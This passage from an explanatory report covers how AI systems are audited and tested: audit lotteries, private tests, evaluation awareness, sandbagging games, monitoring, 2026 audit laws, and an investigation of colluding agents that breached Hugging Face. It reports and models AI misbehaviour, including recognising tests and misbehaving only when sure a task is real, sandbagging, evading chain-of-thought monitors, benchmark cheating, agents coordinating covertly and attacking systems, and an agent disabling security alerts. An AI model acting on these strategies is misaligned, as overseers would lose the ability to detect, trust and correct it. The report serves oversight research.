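| Toss a coin | 40% | 40% | Complies in both areas |

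The coin toss costs no more than the other policies, but it deters neglect in both areas because the developer cannot tell which one is safe to neglect. The auditor should toss the coin only after the developer has finished its work, and must then accept the result. The advantage disappears if the developer can influence the choice or learn it early.

The auditor should sometimes be more likely to check one area than another. If neglecting biological safeguards saved $30 million, deterring it would require a 43% chance of being caught, and choosing which area to check with a fair coin gives only 40%. The auditor could instead check biological safeguards 60% of the time and cyber safeguards 40%. The chances of being caught would then be 48% and 32%, enough to deter neglect of both.

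If the developer treats each area separately, a lottery can deter neglect everywhere when the sum over all areas of

*G*/[power × (*G* + *F*)]

is no more than the number of checks. With the original numbers, each area needs a quarter of a check, so one check could cover four areas. If power in the biological area fell to 40% and the saving there were $30 million, that area alone would need 1.07 checks. One check would then not be enough, however the auditor chose.

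When checks are too scarce to cover every area, spreading them evenly can leave every area with too few to deter neglect. Suppose the auditor can make only one check every three releases. With the original numbers, an even lottery would give a 13% chance of catching neglect in each area, which is too low to deter it. If the auditor instead checked only biological safeguards, at a randomly chosen release, the chance there would rise to 27%, which is enough. The auditor would then have to accept neglect of cyber safeguards or control it another way.

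### The tipping point in auditing many claims

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of benefit and credit claims. In its example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for 2. An audit always reveals a false claim for the larger payment and costs the applicant 4. When the agency audits a share *p* of the larger claims, lying earns 2 − 4*p* on average and telling the truth earns 1, so the two are equal at *p* = 1/4.

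Everyone claims the larger payment if the audit rate is below that level, and nobody lies if it is above. Crossing it raises the agency's payoff, which includes the value of paying the right people and the cost of payments and audits, from 0.25 to nearly 1.88 per applicant. At exactly one-quarter, applicants have no reason to prefer lying or telling the truth, and Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever is worst for the agency. The agency should therefore audit slightly more than a quarter of the larger claims. If audits had only 80% power, the threshold would be 31%.

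When there are more kinds of claim, applicants tell the truth if it earns them more than lying would. The rest make whichever false claim pays best after allowing for the audit risk. An agency that concentrates its audits on one kind of claim may therefore just move the lies to another. If its budget is too small, it may be unable to stop everyone from making the largest claim, however it spreads the audits. In the two-payment example, this happens when the agency can audit at most a quarter of applicants.

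Because the agency in this model commits to its audit rates in advance, higher penalties and cheaper audits never make it worse off.

Das and colleagues also show that when each audit has a cost, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the pattern of claims before setting its rates. This holds for ordinary fines, including any fixed charge plus a multiple of the payment. The proof assumes so many applicants that no single one can noticeably change the overall pattern. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a regulator might gain from reacting to their reports.

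### Why checking what developers report can reward silence

An auditor that reacts to reports might spend most of its time on the hazards a developer discloses. This can discourage disclosure, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked language models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. To check a report, they changed one part of the question at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. The model lost points for any difference between its report and the measured influence.

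Even truthful reports lost points because measured influence could differ from true influence. If changing a part alters the answer half the time, three trials can give a measured influence of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, but never 50%. When checks were allocated in proportion to reported influence, a model could avoid them by reporting an influence of zero.

In a simulation, an agent that chose the most profitable reports hid 36.9% of the factors under this rule. A bonus for reporting factors led it instead to claim influence for factors that had none. When the checks did not depend on the reports, every report was truthful. Making only 10% of the checks independent of the reports restored truthful reporting to about 98%.

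Real language models also switched between hiding factors and telling the truth when the researchers showed them the expected payoff of each choice. The models responded much less when they were given only a description of the audit rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what the rule rewards than of what models will do when they aren't shown the payoffs.

A developer faces a similar incentive if disclosing a hazard leads to expensive tests and possible false alarms that silence would avoid. The same remedy should work here, but the 10% figure may not. Suppose an auditor has ten checks for 20 risk areas and reserves one to assign at random. The auditor then has at most a 5% chance of catching an undisclosed hazard. If developers benefit from concealment until that chance reaches 20%, the auditor would have to reserve at least four of the ten checks, even with perfect tests.

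### Private tests

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* for keeping test questions private and choosing them at random. If an evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing in the evaluation by improving on anything else. A developer that doesn't know which tasks to expect has to prepare for everything it thinks the evaluator might test.

This can even make developers work on dangers the evaluator has never considered, because a developer may know of a risk from its private tests and assume the evaluator knows about it too. Choosing at random from a published list would not have this effect, because the developer could prepare for the whole list and ignore everything else.

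The benefit fades as developers see more of the tests. In the paper's model, the upper limit on the harm from specialising in the test rises in proportion to

tasks seen / (tasks seen + all possible tasks).

If an evaluator has 400 possible tasks and reveals 4 per round, it has revealed 48 after twelve rounds, and the limit is at 11% of its maximum. If it reveals 32 per round, the limit reaches 49%. But scores based on 4 tasks contain nearly three times as much random error as scores based on 32, so the evaluator has to accept less precise scores to keep more tasks secret.

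Truong and colleagues recommend adding tests in neglected areas, using evidence such as user complaints and incident reports. They simulated this with 400 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and an evaluator that initially tested four of eight skills. The harm from specialising kept growing without corrections, but peaked and then fell with them.

Keeping tests secret gives a developer no reason to work on other risks if it correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only a few familiar ones. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check, so readers have to trust the evaluator more. Publishing questions after their last use would reduce this problem, but the evaluator would need a steady supply of new ones. Truong and colleagues note that the benchmark collection HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

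### Following up when the data must stay private

Privacy rules can also leave some risks less visible than others. An auditor that publishes statistics on how a system treats different groups may use differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide whether a particular person's record is in the data. More noise protects people better but makes violations harder to detect. The auditor has a limited privacy allowance to divide among the statistics, and limited staff to follow up on suspicious ones.

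*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that knows how the auditor has divided its resources across areas. The developer puts more safety work into the areas the auditor can see well and less into the others. In one example, three areas each start with a harm of 1, but harm in the first is three times as important to society as harm in either of the others.

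| | Equal attention | More attention to the first area |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of follow-up work on the first area | 33% | 60% |
| Share of privacy allowance for the first area | 33% | 80% |
| Remaining harm in the first area | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Remaining harm in each of the other two | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |

Paying more attention to the first area reduces the weighted total by about 5%. Burnat and Davidson want auditors to minimise a different measure, which gives extra weight to harm in areas that are hard to observe. The same change reduces that measure by 17%. In preliminary simulations, their proposed method for finding better allocations reduced the measure by 5% to 14% when all areas were equally important, and by 20% to 44% when they were not.

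These gains depend on the auditor weighting each kind of harm correctly. In the example, the developer responds to the extra attention to the first area by doing less about the other two, and the unweighted total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. If the three areas were equally important, the extra attention would have made things worse.

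## Can testing still work if the AI system can tell that it is being tested?

An AI system may behave differently in an audit even if its developer has done nothing to game the test. Many current models can often tell a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with this ability could hide harmful behaviour during a test or deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. How much an auditor can still learn depends on how reliably the model recognises tests and how reliably it recognises real use.

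### A game with 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that has built an AI coding assistant. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if none of them produces insecure code. Users then give it 10,000 tasks. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it gains from writing insecure code in real use. This requires only that the assistant behave as if it were pursuing a goal, not that it be conscious or have desires.

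Suppose first that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code on 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is very strong evidence that the assistant is safe.

An assistant that recognises every test can pass them all by writing secure code and still write insecure code in all 10,000 uses. The company therefore still faces a 50% chance of misalignment after the tests.

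If the assistant cannot tell tests from use, it has to misbehave at the same rate *p* in both. Suppose it gains 1 from each piece of insecure code in real use, and nothing from secure code or from staying unreleased. Its average gain is then

10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing | Harms if it passes | Average harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
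| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |

The best rate for the assistant is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the tests catch it 63% of the time, and if it passes, it causes about 10 harms instead of 10,000. A clean result lowers the company's estimate of the chance of misalignment from 50% to about 27%.

If the number of tests doubled, this assistant would halve its rate of misbehaviour, so it would still pass 37% of the time and then cause about 5 harms. The extra tests would reduce harm by making the assistant more cautious, not by catching it more often.

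The assistant's best rate of misbehavior also depends on its payoff from writing secure code. If that payoff is even a thousandth of the payoff from insecure code, the assistant does best never to misbehave, because it would risk losing the payoff from 10,000 ordinary tasks. If secure code instead has a negative payoff as large as insecure code's positive one, the assistant has to misbehave more than half the time to gain anything, and at that rate it almost certainly fails the tests.

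### When more tests add no power

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that usually cannot tell whether it is being tested, but sometimes sees something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain such a giveaway and tests never do. If the assistant writes insecure code only when it is certain that a task is real, it passes however many tests the company runs and still causes about 100 harms.

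With 1,000 tests, a misaligned assistant does best by misbehaving only when it is certain a task is real, provided that at least about 1 in 1,000 real tasks can be recognized with certainty. If only 1 in 10,000 can, the assistant gains more by also misbehaving on some ambiguous tasks, and the tests catch it 59% of the time. But if the company then runs 10,000 tests, ambiguous tasks become too risky, so the assistant waits for certainty and is never caught. Average harm still falls, from about 4 to 1, but a clean result is no longer evidence of whether the assistant is misaligned.

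More tests do help when only tests, and never real tasks, contain giveaways. A task without a giveaway is then probably real. Suppose only 1 test in 10,000 is convincing, meaning it has no giveaway. The assistant's best strategy is to misbehave on every task that doesn't look like a test, and it would pass 1,000 tests about 90% of the time. Running 10,000 tests would cut this to 37%. Making the original 1,000 tests convincing would lower the pass rate by the same amount, and an assistant that passed would then cause about 10 harms instead of 10,000.

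The company may also fail to recognise harm, such as a vulnerability that might look like an honest mistake. If the assistant can cause such harm with no risk of detection, it gains nothing by writing secure code. Even if each hidden harm is worth only a hundredth as much to it as an obvious one, its best strategy is to cause hidden harm on all 10,000 tasks and never risk an obvious one. More tests would not help, as with any fault that a grader never recognises.

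These models are deliberately simple, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating their results as facts about real systems. Unlike the developers in these models, real developers do not reject an AI system after a single failure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra tried to get around a warning or restriction in 19% of runs of one mostly low-stakes test, and OpenAI released it. A misaligned system could therefore misbehave openly at whatever rate its developer tolerated.

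### How often current models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. The models' AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

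Some of this may reflect writing style. Every model judged real sessions produced by Claude models to be less test-like than those produced by other companies' models. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, since a model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers.

The outcome of the game depends on how often a model is certain that it is in real use, which an average score like AUROC doesn't show. A model with an AUROC of 0.76 could still be certain about 1 real task in 1,000.

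Another measure counts how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning without being asked. The table combines figures from OpenAI's system card and a later OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes.

| Setting | Model | Runs whose reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---:|
| Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
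| Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks from inside OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| OpenAI's test of respect for warnings | Six OpenAI models | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| Comparable real use | The same six models | 4.6% to 23.5% |

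The rate depends heavily on the test, so a single figure for a model means little. The last row also shows that models sometimes classify a session as a test when nobody is testing them.

Reports on other recent models mostly show the same pattern. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, notes a rise for that model too, although results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes much higher awareness in Google's newest model and conflicting evidence on whether it matters. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

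Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The company had rated it "very low" when it released Opus 4.8. Good behaviour in tests supports such a rating only if the model would behave the same way in real use.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness, and that reading a model's reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe of a model's internals could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models hold information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they act on it.

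### Does awareness change what models do?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognising the test affects its behaviour, researchers have to change how aware the model is of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, or compare how it behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use.

Some experiments suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions when Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to test awareness and related concepts. Deception and power-seeking changed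 little. Even with the signals suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Anthropic's ordinary tests therefore seem to have made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it is, though suppressing the signals may have affected more than awareness.

Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite at OpenAI. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions, and all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it respected them only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warnings for an attack. The researchers caution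 that they could match tests to real sessions only roughly and that they studied only six models.

Awareness of being tested can cause false alarms as well as misses. AISI faced this problem when it put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real environment. But in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment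 as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much believing an environment is fake affects behavior.

Apollo Research had the same difficulty interpreting a good result. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formulas for detection power, 10,000 runs are plenty to measure a rate this low. But Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days, so Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment at all for this reason.

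### When cheating changes the measurement

A model can also make a test unreliable by cheating, whether or not it is trying to hide anything. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

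The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and running the same tasks again would not narrow the gap if the model kept cheating. METR has few long tasks, so how it scores cheating on just a handful of them can change the estimate a lot. A developer that claimed a horizon below 24 hours would pass under the first estimate and fail under the other two.

A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have completed the task honestly. An auditor can sometimes find out by closing the shortcut and running the task again. Anthropic did this after finding 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached answers on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, by unintended routes. With the leaked answers blocked, the model still solved 8 of the 11 problems, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Repeating tasks that take a skilled human several days would cost much more, and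 the model might find another shortcut.

### An auditing game for hidden abilities

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reported a contest that tested whether auditors could catch models sandbagging, or hiding their abilities. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that were benign. Some also had odd but harmless habits meant to confuse the auditors. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models using test results, the models themselves and a trusted model for comparison. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking exercises and noughts and crosses.

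The blue team worked for 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, then for 80 more with training allowed. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, report the results.

| | Sandbagging models caught | Benign models wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training was allowed | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| After training was allowed | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

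Tossing a coin for each of the five models would give 2.5 correct verdicts on average. The blue team recommended only one model for deployment in its report, and that model was a sandbagger.

The researchers tested ten methods, some of them only after the blue team knew the answers. The table shows how the main ones did.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, by hand and with automated tools | Found no reliable signs of sandbagging |
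| Prompting models to admit to sandbagging | Did not separate sandbaggers from benign models |
| Probes trained to detect deception | Picked out one sandbagger on several tests, but also flagged benign models |
| Probes trained on examples of sandbagging | Caught the same sandbagger on some tests and missed the other |
| Searching internal activations for suspicious features | Found some, but their meaning was open to interpretation |
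| Adding random noise to the model's weights | Sometimes revealed hidden ability, but unreliably and at high computing cost |
| Training the model not to refuse | Did not reveal the hidden ability |
| Training on related tasks | Often worked, but failed when the model sandbagged only on selected tasks |
| Training on the test's own tasks | One worked example restored full performance in every case, but some benign models improved too |

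The last method was the most powerful, but it also caused false alarms. A benign model can improve after training because the auditor's earlier prompts and tools did not bring out its full ability, so treating every improvement as proof of sandbagging will flag some benign models. To avoid this, the auditor would need to know how much benign models usually improve with the same training.

These false alarms don't matter for some audits. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack can rely on its performance after training, and doesn't need to know why it did worse before. The reason matters if the auditor wants to know whether the model is deceptive, since a model that hides one ability may be hiding other things.

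Auditors cannot always train the model, however. They need permission, which many outside evaluators lack, and an example of the task done well, which may be impossible to get for open-ended research. Training also takes time. The blue team never got round to training one sandbagger on the hacking test, and a later check showed that doing so would have raised the model's score sharply.

The contest had only five models and one blue team, so it cannot give a reliable detection rate. Taylor and Bloom also think that real sandbaggers could be easier or harder to catch. A model that decided for itself when to underperform might have to reason about it, and a monitor could read that reasoning. But such a model might also resist the training that worked in the contest. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors,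 which is a reason to doubt that monitoring would make real sandbaggers easier to catch. The result does not show that Astra does this unprompted.

### Making tests more like real use

Auditors can try to remove the signs that reveal a test. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming tool. Astra took over for the last turn of each session, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI then showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of sessions, one real and one replayed, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

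In these replays, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, Astra's advantage was about the same. This suggests that the awareness shown in the models' reasoning did not cause the difference, though awareness they did not write down could have.

Even a realistic test needs many tasks. At Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour, 34 in 54,218, a test of 1,000 tasks would find none about 53% of the time. Small errors can also spoil the realism. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models can recognise even a replay of real conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently, and that a setting which seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

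The game also suggests that even if every test looks like real use, some real tasks may contain things that no test could imitate. A model that misbehaves only on those tasks will pass. Kovařík and colleagues mention the possibility of limiting a released system to situations like those in its tests. For instance, a developer could let a coding assistant use only the tools and types of data that it had in testing. This would make the assistant less useful, and developers would have a commercial reason to lift the limits later.

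### Looking inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs of test awareness or deception in its activations, rather than relying on what the model writes. The auditor can also suppress those signs and run the test again, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the model behaves worse when it no longer seems to recognise the test, its original score was probably too good.

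In the sandbagging game, probes did better than any method based on outputs alone, but the benign models' odd behavior triggered false positives. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested often missed unfamiliar kinds of lies.

Kovařík and colleagues add that an advanced system might also learn to make its internals less informative, though they think this may be harder than fooling an ordinary benchmark. Limited access is a more immediate obstacle. Apollo Research could read Astra's reasoning for only two of the three days it spent testing the system, and could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning at all.

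### Watching the system after release

Monitoring after release looks for harm in real use, so it does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real use. Suppose the coding assistant recognises every test, but the company monitors real use and withdraws the assistant after the first harm it catches. If the monitor catches each harm with probability *m*, the assistant causes 1/*m* harms on average before withdrawal. A monitor that catches only one harm in ten would cut the total from 10,000 to about 10.

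This is a large improvement for harms that a company can survive and repair, but it is much less useful if a single failure could be catastrophic. Like the tests, it fails for any harm that the monitor never recognises.

OpenAI monitors all use of Astra that involves tools. In one series of trials, it told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage, such as switching off monitoring, alongside an ordinary programming task. A strict monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost every attempt, while monitors with access only to the reasoning missed many more. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give an incident the highest priority, the level that immediately alerts the security team.

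Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as models gain more control over what they write. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions to change the style or content of their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. So far, OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so reading its reasoning may still help when a harmful task requires a lot of thought.

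Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Real use can reveal more ordinary problems. One agent inside OpenAI switched off security alerts because a user had asked it not to send Slack messages, and it interpreted the request as including the alerts. A monitor that notices this would be useful even if nobody suspected the agent of scheming.

### Will convincing tests remain possible?

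Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests that a model can't distinguish from real use. Developers control what the model sees, and they can record real sessions and replay them. Better AI systems can also help build better simulations. OpenAI's replays offer some support for this view, since GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was close to chance when it tried to distinguish them from the original sessions.

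Others expect testing to fail once systems become capable enough. A more capable system can pick up fainter clues, and a test has to be consistent in every detail that the system might check. Awareness of being tested has risen with new models at several companies, which fits this view. People who hold it also worry that work on better tests will create a false sense of safety in the meantime.

Kovařík and colleagues treat this as an open question that depends on whether the ability to build convincing tests improves faster than the ability to see through them. They consider the evidence that testing will eventually fail "far from conclusive". The game gives a reason to be less optimistic than the replay results alone would suggest. The 42.6% success rate is for the typical replay, but a system that waits until it is certain it isn't being tested needs only an occasional real task that no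 test could resemble.

Even if models learn to recognise every test, auditors will still be able to show that a model has a dangerous ability, because completing a difficult attack in a well-controlled test shows that the model can do it. But auditors could no longer treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks the ability, since it may be deliberately underperforming. Nor could they treat good behaviour during a test as evidence that the model will behave well after release.

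## Do the AI audit arrangements of 2026 secure detection power?

To find problems, an auditor needs time, access and a reason to look hard. In 2026, several American states passed laws on AI auditing, six companies signed a voluntary accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. These arrangements should lead to more audits, and they give a few evaluators much more access. But their known terms don't set a minimum detection power or provide for a second team to look for what the first one missed.

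### What the laws require

Most American proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against stated criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the main measures, five of which appear below.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditor? |
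|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | No | A state agency designates IVOs that apply |
| California AB 1405 | Passed September 2026 | No | Auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No | The state selects up to five IVOs for a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed July 2026 | Yes, large developers, every year from 2028 | No approving body specified |
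| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, very large developers, every six months | US Department of Commerce |

Illinois requires an audit every year, which raises the chance that a violation is caught. The requirement also works as a commitment, since the auditor can't skip a year to save money. But leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a tracker that Kalkar and colleagues cite. At that pace, five of every six models would come out between annual audits. This gap matters less if the auditor examines the company's general practices than if it tests a particular model.

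Illinois requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. If an audit fee counts as financial dependence, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. Otherwise, a developer can still choose a lenient auditor and pay it.

Under California's SB 813, good auditors can earn an official designation, but nobody has to hire one, so a developer that expects to fail can avoid being audited. Connecticut's pilot rewards participation by letting a company that passes use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This also makes the pilot more attractive to developers with bad systems. Suppose passing saved a company $20 million in legal costs on average, the audit cost $1 million and failing carried no penalty. The audit would then have to miss fewer than 5% of bad systems to keep those developers away.

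A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might attract more auditors to a small field. But in the effort model of Gao, Lu and Yang, auditors work less when they lose less from an exposed failure, and the draft would remove one penalty for carelessly missing a problem.

Many of the bills acknowledge that there are no settled standards for testing AI systems or for judging the organisations that test them. The FRONTIER AI Act would have CAISI develop some. Kalkar and colleagues also object that the measures concentrate on catastrophic risks from the models themselves and neglect more common harms that arise in use. An auditor that did everything the Illinois law requires might have good detection power for bioweapons risks but none for discrimination by a hiring tool.

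The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a stronger right of access. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is meant for suspected breaches and serious risks, not routine audits. Routine outside testing depends on a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

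### The White House accord and other voluntary testing

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. A company could keep this promise by hiring an evaluator that runs only a superficial test. NPR adds that without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

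Developers can also decline government tests. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September, Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

The US government has its own voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. This is nearly the opposite of keeping tests private from developers. The companies learn how the evaluation works, while customers and outside researchers can't tell how much a good result means. (The framework may not contain the test questions themselves, in which case the companies gain less from seeing it.)

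### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

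Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator under the terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the highest level, with access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

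Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Inexperienced evaluators make mistakes that a developer could correct. But they also have the most to gain from being invited back, so they are the least able to resist the influence that approval rights give Anthropic.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, so Accenture could lose much more than an audit fee if a harsh report damaged the relationship. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. American law already bars financial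 auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not yet settled.

With four months inside OpenAI, Apollo Research should be able to follow up many more leads than in its three-day test of GPT-6 Astra. But an embedded evaluator also depends on staff being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could lose access to information that no contract can guarantee them.

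### Six days investigating the Hugging Face break-in

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an outside team's findings can depend on the time and data a developer chooses to provide. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three investigators could learn.

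They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. These limits would have applied however skilled the researchers were.

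OpenAI initially planned one two-day visit, then invited the team back twice. The table shows what changed. The transcripts record each agent's actions and reasoning. The rate limit capped how much text the team's AI tools could process.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Rate limit (tokens per minute) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 29–31 July | about 285 | 40 million |
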